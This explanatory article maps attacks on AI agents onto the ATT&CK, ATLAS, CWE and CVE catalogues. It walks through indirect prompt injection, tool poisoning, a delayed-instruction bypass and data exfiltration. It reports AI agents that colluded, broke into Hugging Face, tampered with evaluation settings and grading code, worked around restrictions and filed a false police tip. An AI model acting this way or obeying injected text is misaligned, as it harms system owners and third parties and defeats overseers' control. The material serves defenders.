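# How ATT&amp;CK, ATLAS, CWE and CVE apply to attacks on AI agents

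## What the four catalogues record and how an AI agent works

ATT&CK, ATLAS, CWE and CVE are public catalogues that give security teams shared terms for describing attacks on computer systems and the flaws behind them. ATT&CK and ATLAS list what attackers do. CWE lists kinds of mistake in software and hardware, and CVE numbers individual flaws in specific products. All except ATLAS were developed mainly around conventional software, such as web servers and office networks. An AI agent, a newer kind of target, is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by reading files, sending email or running commands.

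Suppose a company uses an agent to handle its correspondence with suppliers, and a stranger gets the agent to send out confidential price lists. The security team has to name what the attacker did, so that other teams can look for the same thing, and name the flaw, so that whoever is responsible knows what to repair. Somebody then has to say what the fix is and who must install it. After a break-in at an ordinary web server, each of these details has an established place in one of the catalogues, but for the attack on the agent, the team may find an entry that fits, one that partly fits, or none.

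### The catalogues and who runs them

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, is involved in all four catalogues. It started ATT&CK in 2013 to document how skilled, persistent intruders behaved inside company networks running Windows, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. MITRE first used it in an internal research project, where testers needed a common list of behaviours to check whether monitoring data from individual computers could reveal intruders who had already got in. ATT&CK now also covers macOS, Linux, cloud services, network devices and phones. Its analysts work mainly from public reports of real intrusions and update the catalogue twice a year.

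ATT&CK has two basic units. A tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting a first foothold, and a technique is a way of achieving it. A typical entry is technique T1190, MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018), which belongs to the tactic Initial Access and covers attackers who get in through a weakness in an internet-facing system. The entry starts with a description and a list of seven platforms. Its "procedure examples" are a long list of named groups and campaigns, with a line on what each one did. The hacking group APT39, for instance, used SQL injection (explained below). The entry then gives eight mitigations and a detection strategy, which is a sequence of events to look for in the logs: odd requests, a burst of server errors, a web server process that suddenly starts a command shell, and a connection to an unfamiliar outside address.

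Two of the examples under T1190 already involve AI. In both, attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against someone else's server. The vulnerability was in an ordinary server, so neither case is an attack on an agent.

ATLAS is MITRE's companion to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems, and it uses the same layout of tactics and techniques. Its entry for prompt injection, for example, has an identifier (AML.T0051), a description, a tactic, sub-techniques, mitigations and links to case studies, which include both real incidents and demonstrations by researchers.

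CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists types of mistakes rather than what attackers do. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* quotes a definition of a weakness as a condition in software, firmware, hardware or a service that "could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the list, and an institute that MITRE operates manages it. Each entry has a definition, a level of abstraction, the usual consequences, code examples and ways to prevent the mistake, but names no product.

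CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) assigns numbers to vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is an exploitable instance of a weakness in a particular product. Many organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), assign the numbers and publish the records, each within an agreed scope. A CNA is often the maker of the product. MITRE acts as the programme's secretariat, and a board approves the rules. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) require each record to identify at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type of vulnerability, describe it in prose and link to at least one public reference. The rules do not require a severity score, but most readers look for one. The score usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10 based on its properties. FIRST,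 an international association of incident response teams, maintains CVSS.

### One ordinary flaw, from number to patch

Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A website that looks up a customer by surname builds an SQL command containing that surname. If the program pastes in whatever the visitor typed, the typed characters can change the command. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry for this weakness, gives the harmless example of the name O'Reilly, which contains an apostrophe, the character SQL uses to mark where a piece of text ends. In an SQL injection attack, the attacker deliberately types such characters to make the database run a command that the programmer never wrote. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately. The entry recommends mechanisms of this kind because they "automatically enforce the separation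 between data and code".

In May 2026, the makers of Drupal, a free system for building websites, had to deal with an SQL injection flaw in the layer of code meant to clean up database queries. Drupal (2026) warned that on sites using the PostgreSQL database, anonymous visitors could inject SQL commands, which could leak information and, in some cases, give them control of the server.

Drupal is itself a CNA. The copy of the record at GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, shows that Drupal reserved the number CVE-2026-9082 on 20 May, made the flaw public at 18:08 UTC that day and published the record about twelve minutes later. The record lists six ranges of affected versions, the earliest starting at 8.9.0, and refers to CWE-89. Anyone who runs a Drupal site can compare its version number with those ranges to see whether it is affected.

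Although this was an ordinary flaw with a known cause, it received three different scores within a week. The CVSS entries in the record describe a simple attack that works over the network, needs no account or user action, and seriously damages secrecy, integrity and availability. The formula gives 3.9 for ease of exploitation and 5.9 for impact, which add up to 9.8. The Hacker News (2026) reported 6.5 in the first days, before CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Drupal Core* (2026) gave 9.8 on 26 May. Drupal rated the flaw 20 out of 25 on its own scale, which, unlike the CVSS entries in the record, allows for how common the vulnerable set-up is.

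When Drupal announced the flaw, it named a fixed release for each branch of its software (11.3.10 for sites on 11.3, and so on). Because the flaw was severe, it also offered patches on a best-effort basis for versions it no longer supported. Drupal rated exploitation as "theoretical" in its advisory, but attackers were exploiting the flaw less than two days later. NIST's *CVE-2026-9082 Detail* shows that CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 22 May, with a deadline of 27 May for action.

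On 9 June, the network company Cloudflare switched two firewall rules from logging suspicious requests to blocking them, as a stopgap for sites that had not yet updated. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026) labels both rules with the CVE number; one inspects the address of a request and the other its body. The CWE-89 entry rates application firewalls as moderately effective, since they may not cover every route by which input arrives.

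Analysts use ATT&CK to describe actual intrusions. The Drupal record has a CWE number but no ATT&CK technique, so an analyst has to make that connection. This is easy for SQL injection in general, because MITRE's *TID-320*, a page in its separate catalogue of threats to embedded devices, links the attack to both CWE-89 and T1190. CISA and the FBI used ATT&CK to describe how the CL0P ransomware gang had exploited a single SQL injection vulnerability in the file-transfer product MOVEit (CISA, 2023). Defenders can use the CVE number in such an advisory to identify which product to patch, and the techniques to decide what else to look for in the network.

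### The parts of an agent

The company's correspondence agent receives text from several sources during one job, rather than from a single field where a visitor types a surname. The table follows the job in order.

| Part | In the example | Where outside text can enter |
|---|---|---|
| User request | An employee asks for a summary of the week's mail from suppliers | If the user is the attacker, or pastes in text from elsewhere |
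| System instructions | Standing orders from the developer or the company: the agent's role, its limits, its tone | Normally nowhere |
| Tool descriptions | Short texts that present each tool to the model: search the mail, open a file, send a message | Wherever an outsider wrote the tool |
| Retrieved content | The suppliers' messages and attachments | Nearly everywhere; outsiders wrote most of it |
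| Model output | The summary, or a request to use a tool | Nowhere directly, but everything above shapes it |
| Tool call | The surrounding software runs the tool the model asked for and returns the result | In the result, which the model reads as further text |
| Memory | Notes that the agent keeps for later jobs | Whenever the agent saves something it has read |

A tool is a function or service that an agent can call. The model only produces text. When that text is a request to send a message, ordinary software around the model sends the message. The loop from retrieved content to tool call may repeat dozens of times before the employee sees an answer.

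The first four rows of the table reach the model as one long sequence of text. Developers label the parts and train models to give the system instructions more weight than a stranger's e-mail. But that weighting is a learned tendency, and nothing in the software enforces it the way a parameterised query keeps a surname from being run as a command. In the leak, one supplier's message could have contained wording that the model treated as an order. The model called the mail tool to send a message with the price lists attached, and the tool, which had permission to send mail, sent it.

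### Prompt injection, MCP, skills and tool poisoning

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it to the model and indirect if it arrives in content that the agent reads, as in the leak. Usage varies. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for instructions hidden in outside data and classifies attacks through the user's own input as "jailbreak", an attempt to get past a model's safety training. Anyone who compares incident reports has to check which sense each writer means.

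MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to servers that offer tools and data. The host, which is the application that contains the agent, requests the names, descriptions and parameters of each server's tools and loads them into the model's context, usually alongside the system instructions. When a request comes in, the model chooses a tool based on the descriptions, and the server runs it and returns the result. Outside developers can therefore add tools to an agent with little effort. Li and colleagues report that these developers put thousands of MCP servers into use in less than a year.

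A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that adds an ability to an agent, such as filling in a certain form or preparing a quarterly report. The agent is supposed to follow those instructions, so whoever writes a skill has considerable influence over what the agent does.

Tool poisoning means putting malicious content or behaviour in a tool's description, code or responses while presenting the tool as harmless. Li and colleagues use the term only for malicious instructions in the description, and they treat it as a special form of indirect prompt injection. They credit Beurer-Kellner and Fischer with first showing how serious it was for MCP. These attacks are awkward to defend against because the host loads descriptions when it connects to a server, which puts the poisoned text in the model's context before anyone has called the tool. If the host is connected to a legitimate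 server and a malicious one at once, the model receives both sets of descriptions, and the malicious server's descriptions can affect how it uses the legitimate server's tools.

### What the ordinary cycle takes for granted

The Drupal case was quick to match to the catalogues because it clearly met several conditions that nobody had to check. In the case of the leaked price lists, each of those conditions is uncertain.

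ATT&CK describes the behaviour of adversaries, so it applies only when there is an attacker, such as the stranger in the team's case. But an agent can also send the wrong file because it misread an honest, badly worded message, and the log of its actions might look much the same as in an attack.

Drupal's query layer was faulty because it failed to do its only job. A faulty product is harder to identify in the leak. The mail tool worked, and the model followed persuasive text, as models are known to do. The company let a single agent both read mail from strangers and send files out. The fault might lie with any of the suppliers, or in the combination of their products, which no supplier sold.

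Even if an AI agent counts as a product, it may not have a clear version. The Drupal record depends on version numbers that a site's owner can look up. A company that rents a model over the internet may not learn when the provider changes it, and the agent's behaviour also depends on its system instructions, connected tools and memory at the time.

A request that exploits the Drupal flaw should work again on the same unpatched site. An attack on an AI agent can be harder to repeat because language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a message that works once may fail the next time. This complicates both proving that a flaw exists and scoring it.

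Drupal could tell the owners of 11.3 sites to patch them by installing 11.3.10. The agent's owners might get a retrained model, a filter on incoming mail, or advice to remove the agent's permission to send attachments. Removing that permission would stop this leak, but the company would lose a feature it presumably wanted. A filter or a retrained model would make the next leak less likely, though somebody would have to measure by how much.

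## ATT&amp;CK: observed attackers and the case of a hijacked agent

Until October 2026, the security team with the leaked price lists would have found no technique for prompt injection in ATT&CK. MITRE had mentioned the attack only in passing. An April entry on invisible characters, reproduced by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, says that some adversaries use them to hide prompt injections in emails and documents. The October release added two techniques specifically for prompt injection, more than three years after researchers demonstrated the indirect kind in early 2023. Much of that delay comes from how MITRE decides what to include in the catalogue.

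### How a behaviour gets an entry

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". According to the security company SCYTHE's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Just Dropped. Here's What Changed and Why It Matters* (2026), MITRE adds a technique only after somebody has seen it in real operations. Even a convincing conference demonstration would not normally be enough. In February 2026 MITRE set up an advisory council with members from Microsoft, Google, CISA and other organisations. The council only advises, and MITRE still decides what goes into ATT&CK.

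Once there is evidence, MITRE's analysts must place the behaviour under at least one tactic. They then fill in the rest of the entry, including the groups and campaigns that used it, mitigations and detection. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), version 18 replaced the old detection notes in October 2025 with detection strategies, each made up of "analytics" that describe what to look for. The analytics draw on "data components", ATT&CK's name for kinds of log data, such as records of new processes or network connections.

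An entry can meet these requirements and still leave a defender with little to do. One example is *Query Public AI Services*, an AI technique from April 2026 that covers attackers who use public AI models to research their targets. The evidence comes from Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group that used language models to find think tanks, government bodies and experts to target with deceptive emails. MITRE says preventive controls are of little use because the behaviour happens outside the target's systems. A company's own logs will probably never contain a trace of it. For detection, MITRE says the target can see little of this activity and might do better to watch for later stages, such as the attacker's first attempt to get in.

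### What versions 19 and 20 added

MITRE released ATT&CK version 19 on 28 April 2026 and version 20 on 13 October. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the biggest structural change in April was splitting the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth, which covers ways of going unnoticed, and Defense Impairment, which covers ways of breaking the defender's tools. That change was unrelated to AI. Before then, ATT&CK already had an entry for attackers who obtain AI tools, Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007). The April release added more techniques that practitioners associate with attackers' use of AI, which Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes.

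MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" for October in the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks. Rees's study guide to the new version, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, marks the two prompt injection techniques as new.

| Release | Technique | Tactic | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Query Public AI Services (T1682) | Reconnaissance | Using public AI models to research targets |
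| April | Generate Content (T1683) | Resource Development | Producing written or other material for an operation |
| April | Social Engineering (T1684) | Stealth | Manipulating people through any channel; includes impersonation and email spoofing |
| October | Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | Execution | Getting a model to follow instructions in content that it reads |
| October | Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) | Execution | Getting a model to follow instructions that the attacker gives it directly |

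*MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese news report on the release, also lists the removal of data by AI agents among the additions. These additions are a small part of a catalogue that grew from 222 to 227 techniques between the two releases.

Each release also added a campaign in which attackers used AI. April's was an espionage operation from September 2025, which MITRE calls the Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign because Anthropic's model Claude carried out most of it. October's was a breach of Mexican government systems that began in December 2025.

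MITRE places prompt injection under Execution, the tactic for getting the attacker's commands to run on someone else's system. Other techniques under this tactic include command-line scripts and scheduled jobs. MITRE therefore treats the attacker's text as a kind of program and the model as the thing that runs it. That is a fair description of what happens when a supplier's message causes an agent to call the mail tool. But it uses "execution" more loosely than usual, because a command shell runs every valid command it receives, while a model follows an injected instruction only some of the time.

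### AI as the attacker's instrument

ATT&CK works best when the attacker is the one using the AI. MITRE records that in the espionage campaign, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, probably linked to China, used Claude Code agents and MCP tools against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Human operators broke the work into small tasks and left most of it to the agents.

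MITRE's table for the campaign has 26 lines, and only one, Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence, refers to AI by name. Claude Code scanned ranges of addresses, looked for vulnerable services, exploited one of them to get in, listed accounts, read passwords and certificates from configuration files, created a hidden account and copied databases. Each action matched a technique that an analyst could have used for a human intruder.

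The breach in Mexico looks much the same. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* summarises the findings of the security firm Gambit, which attributed the intrusion to a single person. The attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to do reconnaissance, run commands, exploit flaws and analyse the stolen data. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the attacker took 195 million citizen records, or 150 gigabytes of data. Gambit counted at least nine public bodies among the victims. Dragos, an industrial security company that helped with part of the analysis, counts eleven and a water utility in its *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*.

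The attack on the utility, which serves the Monterrey area, came closest to something new. After breaking into the office network, the attacker tried to reach the operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. Dragos found that the AI had identified those systems as a possible target without any prompting about industrial control. But Dragos' *AI in the Breach* also concludes that current models add no new capability specific to such systems and only make them easier for an intruder in the office network to notice. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, by WaterISAC, the water companies' information-sharing body, likewise says that the AI sped up the use of known techniques but has not brought new ones "yet". THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports similar findings in research from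 around the Black Hat security conference in August.

Ordinary traces also remain useful when an attacker uses an AI model, because the attacker still needs somewhere to send the stolen data. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a campaign aimed at Mexican federal agencies. Starting from the address of the server that received the stolen data, it found a certificate that covered five subdomains, whose names suggested the intended targets.

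The main complaint about ATT&CK's coverage comes from Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). The paper examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It broke the accounts' activity into 13,873 observations and matched all of them to ATT&CK version 18. The matches covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in that version.

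Guru and colleagues picked these accounts from a larger number because they knew enough about each account's activity to map it to ATT&CK, which made a perfect score more likely. The study therefore shows that ATT&CK can describe a great deal of AI-assisted crime, but we can't tell from it how much ATT&CK would miss in the accounts that Anthropic left out.

Guru and colleagues found no way in ATT&CK to record that an AI had run the operation. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. GTG-1002 scored 100. They counted 30 techniques for it, fewer than for several low-risk accounts. Across the sample, the number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). In their view, GTG-1002 stood out because its software let the model chain steps and decide what to do next,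 and ATT&CK has no identifier for that. They ask for new "cross-cutting" categories for autonomous behaviour, and Anthropic is discussing the matter with MITRE.

MITRE's and Anthropic's lists for GTG-1002 also differ. For example, Guru and colleagues mention remote logins over SSH and compression of stolen data. Neither appears in MITRE's table, although MITRE's summary of the campaign mentions movement between machines. MITRE works mainly from public reports, while Anthropic could read the attacker's sessions with the model. For this type of attack, the public catalogue therefore depends heavily on what a few AI companies choose to publish.

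Whether ATT&CK should include autonomy depends on its purpose. A technique is a way of achieving an aim, whereas "an AI decided to do this" describes who chose the action and could apply to any technique. Positive Technologies defends ATT&CK's current approach on the grounds that MITRE catalogues behaviour rather than tools, and that AI makes the same behaviour faster and cheaper. A defender who finds a new hidden account has to remove it whether a person or a model created it.

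Speed does change the defender's job, though. WaterISAC notes that the attacker in Monterrey, who had shown no expertise in industrial systems, was looking for a way into them within hours of entering the office network. A team that expects days between those two steps will respond too late. A campaign attribute such as "mostly automated" would record this without making autonomy a technique. It would be most useful to AI companies, who can see the prompts, while a victim would usually have to guess from the pace of events. MITRE's summary of the October release mentions no such attribute, and the number of tactics stayed at fifteen.

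### When the victim's own agent does the work

The email arrived through the normal mail server, and the agent had permission for everything it did next. The stranger obtained the price lists without stealing a password, installing a program or opening a connection to the company's network.

Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning one that uses its own authority for someone else's purpose. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept statistics on its own use. The billing records were in the same folder. A user who had no right to touch those records asked the compiler to save some output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The compiler wrote the output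 there and destroyed the records. No access check failed, because the user had permission to run the compiler and the compiler had permission to write to the file.

The usual remedy is to make the deputy act with the rights of whoever made the request. This works if the program can identify the requester. An AI agent often cannot, because the model receives instructions and data together, a problem the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also describes in its guidance on prompt injection. When the correspondence agent calls the mail tool, the call carries the agent's own permissions. The tool receives a recipient, a subject and an attachment, none of which shows whether the call originated with the employee or with a supplier's message.

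A 2025 demonstration follows the same pattern. PromptRiskDB, a public collection of attacks on AI models, describes how researchers at the security company Cato Networks submitted a support ticket from outside an organisation. An employee or automated process inside the organisation then used an AI agent to handle the ticket, and the agent followed the outsider's instructions with the insider's privileges. The outsider needed only the right to file a ticket, which support desks give to everyone.

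The October release lets an analyst at least name the central step in such an attack. In the price-list case, the supplier's message is indirect prompt injection, T1698, and the outgoing mail is a form of exfiltration, ATT&CK's tactic for getting data out. The stages that usually come before and between these steps are missing. The attacker gained no foothold in the ordinary sense, stole no credentials, and didn't need to explore the network because the agent already knew where the price lists were. This is still a legitimate ATT&CK description, because attackers often skip tactics. But a defender has fewer chances to notice the attack, since it has only two steps and both look like ordinary office work.

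ATT&CK's closest older match is Valid Accounts (T1078), which covers attackers who log in with real credentials. Defenders have learned to spot stolen accounts by signs such as a login from a new country, at an odd hour, or on an unknown device. These signs don't help detect a hijacked correspondence agent, which runs on its usual server and sends mail all day.

Detection would have to connect what the agent read with what it did next. It might be suspicious, for example, if the agent opens a message from outside and then, within the same job, sends an internal file to an address the employee never mentioned. ATT&CK's detection strategies could describe such a sequence, since they already describe chains of events for attacks such as the exploitation of a web server. But a mail server records only that the agent's account sent a message, so a company would also need to log the text that reached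 the model, each tool call with its details, and a link between them. MITRE added no new data component for company networks in October, leaving the total at 106, so an analyst using ATT&CK's terms would presumably have to file prompts and tool calls under a general heading such as Application Log Content.

Public reports suggest that prompt injection met ATT&CK's standard of evidence by October. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* documents indirect prompt injection on real web pages. OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild*, a summary of that research, counts 22 ways attackers had embedded instructions, with aims ranging from minor disruption to destroying data. Some attackers wanted an AI system to approve advertisements that it should have rejected, and others wanted better search rankings. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill,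 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for the technique. This evidence shows that attackers try indirect prompt injection, but there is much less evidence of how often an agent complied and somebody lost something as a result.

ATLAS covers agents in more detail than ATT&CK. Its *AI Agent* technique, for example, covers attackers who control a victim's agent over an extended period and use it to carry out commands.

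### What one victim can pass on to the next

After an ordinary break-in, a security team usually shares indicators of compromise, which are traces that others can search for in their own systems. The simplest, called atomic indicators, are single values such as a server's address or a file's hash (a short code calculated from the file's contents). They are easy to share, and a firewall can check for thousands of them automatically.

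The price-list leak produced very few indicators. The attack used no malicious program, so there is no file to hash, and the data left through the company's own mail server. The team could share the address that sent the message and the one that received the attachments. Both are useful, although the attacker can replace them in minutes.

The most informative trace is the message itself, but a prompt is harder to use as an indicator than a file hash. An attacker can reword or translate the message without changing the request, and a hash of the original won't match the new version. A filter that matches meaning instead of exact words will catch more variants, but it will also flag legitimate mail. A real customer might write "please send the current price list to my colleague", which is the kind of request the agent is meant to answer.

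Sharing the text is also risky. Anyone who can copy a prompt can use it, whereas using a virus sample takes some skill. Many security teams now use AI to read threat reports, and an agent that summarises a report containing a malicious prompt may follow it. Removing the dangerous part makes the report safe but may leave other teams with nothing to search for. The surrounding text may also contain the victim's correspondence or its agent's system instructions, which the victim would rather keep private.

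The security company CrowdStrike avoids part of this by cataloguing methods instead of texts. Its list gives each method of prompt injection a number. IM0018, for instance, covers cases where a user makes a harmless request but unknowingly brings malicious instructions into the material that a model reads, perhaps by forwarding an email or uploading an attachment. Two companies could both report IM0018 and know that they had seen the same kind of attack without sharing its text. The number also still applies if an attacker rewords the instructions. But IM0018 is much more like an ATT&CK technique than an indicator, so nobody can load it into a mail filter, and it belongs to one company.

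Scepticism about atomic indicators predates AI agents. MITRE's entry on public AI services advises companies to design defences that do not rely on them. *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary* (Beckwith, 2026), an opinion piece in TechRadar, argues that AI attacks call for detection based on behaviour. This seems overstated for attackers who merely use AI, given how much Unit 42 learned from one server address. The argument is stronger for hijacked agents, because attackers can easily change the words and addresses, while the agent's sequence of reading and acting is harder to disguise.

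That sequence is also difficult to share between organisations. "An agent read an outside message and then sent an internal file to a new address" is suspicious at a company whose agent only writes summaries, but routine at one whose agent answers sales enquiries. Each organisation would have to adapt the rule to what its own agent normally does, so a warning from the first victim would help the second decide what to look for but leave it most of the work of writing the rule.

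### Harm without an attacker

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the company was evaluating their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

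Five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to the company's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

For Hugging Face, this was a break-in, and its security team had good reason to use ATT&CK. The techniques describe actions on a system, which leave the same traces whoever is responsible. The rest of the catalogue fits less well. MITRE would have to decide whether several hundred copies of a model count as a group. It would also need to know what the agents were after to place each action under a tactic. METR could form a view of their aims because it examined their behaviour and reasoning, but an outside analyst with only the victim's logs might reasonably have blamed a criminal gang.

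Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less dramatic events, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

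In one of those cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the tip had been marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". ATT&CK is of little use here because the website was meant to receive tips from the public. The harm lay in the tip being false and in the time an officer might have spent on it. An analyst could stretch a deception technique to cover the event, but that would suggest an intention to mislead the police for some gain, and there is no public evidence of that.

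This is not always easy to distinguish from an ordinary attack. In Monterrey a criminal was plainly in charge, but the AI singled out the industrial systems without being asked. MITRE can record that step under the attacker's campaign because a human started the operation with hostile intent and accepted the result. At OpenAI, the humans had also told their agents to practise attacks, but against other targets. The two cases differ in the purpose of the people involved, which logs rarely show.

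If agents will sometimes break into systems that nobody told them to attack, defenders should prepare for it, and they can use ATT&CK to do so without a change in its scope. Hugging Face can describe each action with existing technique numbers, and other companies can check whether they would have noticed the same actions. Preparing for such attacks therefore doesn't require MITRE to list OpenAI's agents alongside groups such as Kimsuky.

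The remedies differ as well. A spy who finds one way blocked will look for another, so ATT&CK's entries on groups record how their methods change over the years. The developer of a misbehaving agent can switch it off, change its training or take away its internet access, as Anthropic did. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. To judge this negligence claim, a court will want to know what the developer tested and what it knew beforehand, which ATT&CK doesn't record.

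Databases of AI incidents suit such events better because they start from the harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classifies events as AI incidents or hazards. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) is its entry on Monterrey, and the same format could record the false police tip. But the entry gives a defender much less information to act on. It has a short summary, which the site labels as AI-generated, and an explanation of why the monitor classified the event as it did. Ideally, a record of the Hugging Face incident would identify the harm and the responsible developer, as an incident database does, and describe the individual actions in ATT&CK's terms.

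### Why the evidence rule is worth its cost

ATT&CK's strength is that a team can assume real attackers have done everything in it. Companies use the list to decide which logs to buy, which alarms to write and which attacks to rehearse. In a 2022 survey that MITRE cites, more than 80 per cent of North American organisations called ATT&CK critical or very important to their security operations. It already has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, more than most teams can cover. Researchers constantly publish new ways to mislead language models. If each one became a technique, a small team could spend its year preparing for attacks that no criminal has tried.

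A narrow ATT&CK is also easier to defend because MITRE can cover the remainder in ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, write that ATLAS is needed because traditional security models, though still essential, do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. ATLAS accepts demonstrations by researchers, so a team that wants early warning can look there and keep ATT&CK for what has already happened. Including accidents in ATT&CK would also make its data less reliable. Analysts count how often a technique appears to judge what attackers prefer, and several hundred agents repeating one another's mistakes in a single evaluation would badly distort the count.

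The evidence rule works only if victims notice attacks and report them, which weakens this argument. That assumption has been tolerable for break-ins that leave strange files and connections behind. A hijacked agent leaves neither, so a company whose agent has sent out its price lists may not find out until a competitor undercuts its prices. Successful attacks of this kind are therefore likely to be missing from the public reports that MITRE reads, and a shortage of cases may reflect poor logging as much as a lack of interest among criminals. Better records from agents would help more than a lower standard of evidence, because MITRE could then apply its existing rule instead of filling the gap with guesses.

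## ATLAS: techniques written for AI systems and agents

The team with the leaked price lists can record more of the attack in ATLAS than in ATT&CK. In ATT&CK, the attack has two steps, the prompt injection and the outgoing mail. The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), which is available as a single data file, has separate entries for at least four steps.

| Event | ATLAS entry | Tactic | Maturity |
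|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's message arrives in the mailbox | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | Initial Access, Persistence | Demonstrated |
| The model follows the instructions in it | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Execution | Demonstrated |
| The agent fetches the price lists | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0085.001) | Collection | Demonstrated |
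| The agent mails them to the stranger | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Exfiltration | Realized |

"Demonstrated" means that testers have made the technique work on a realistic system, and "realized" that a real attacker has used it.

With four entries instead of two, the team can look for a defence at each step. For example, MITRE recommends restricting an agent's tools once untrusted text has entered the model's context. Under that rule, the mail tool would have needed an employee's approval after the agent had read the stranger's message. But the correspondence agent reads outside mail in almost every job, so employees would be approving messages all day. An attacker may also be able to get around the restriction by delaying the agent's action, a technique ATLAS lists as Delay Execution of LLM Instructions. In 2024, the security blog Embrace the Red showed that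 Google's Gemini, which had a restriction of this kind, could pick up instructions in one turn of a conversation and act on them in the next.

One ATLAS case study closely resembles the leak. In June 2025, researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, built a customer service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modelled on one built by the consultancy McKinsey. The agent watched a mailbox, looked up each customer's history and emailed the right consultant. The researchers sent it messages that got it to retrieve private customer records and send them out with its own email tool. Microsoft fixed the problem, and those messages no longer work, although MITRE warns that others might. The exercise is good evidence that the attack is practical on a commercial platform, but it doesn't show that criminals have tried it.

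### What an entry contains

Each technique has a name, an identifier, a description and a creation date, and belongs to one or more tactics. Fourteen of the 16 ATLAS tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers every way of reaching a model, from ordinary use of a product to a full copy of the model's internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a substitute model to practise on. Both tactics reflect the attacks ATLAS first described. In one case study MITRE added in 2020, researchers at Palo Alto Networks altered malicious web traffic until a model trained to detect such traffic let it through.

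The platform field shows what kind of system a technique applies to. Its four values are Predictive AI (models that classify or score things), Generative AI, Agentic AI and Enterprise (the ordinary company systems around the AI). Of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques in the July file, 119 list Agentic AI, and 27 of those list no other platform. Most of the 119 also list other kinds of AI, because an attack such as tampering with hardware works on an agent much as it does on any other model.

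A team that filters the catalogue for Agentic AI will miss entries it needs. Drive-by Compromise covers an agent that retrieves a prompt injection while fetching a web page for its user, but its only platform label is Enterprise. Web Session Cookie covers attackers who use a stolen login cookie to get into chat histories and agent control panels, but it is labelled only Predictive AI, which looks like a mistake.

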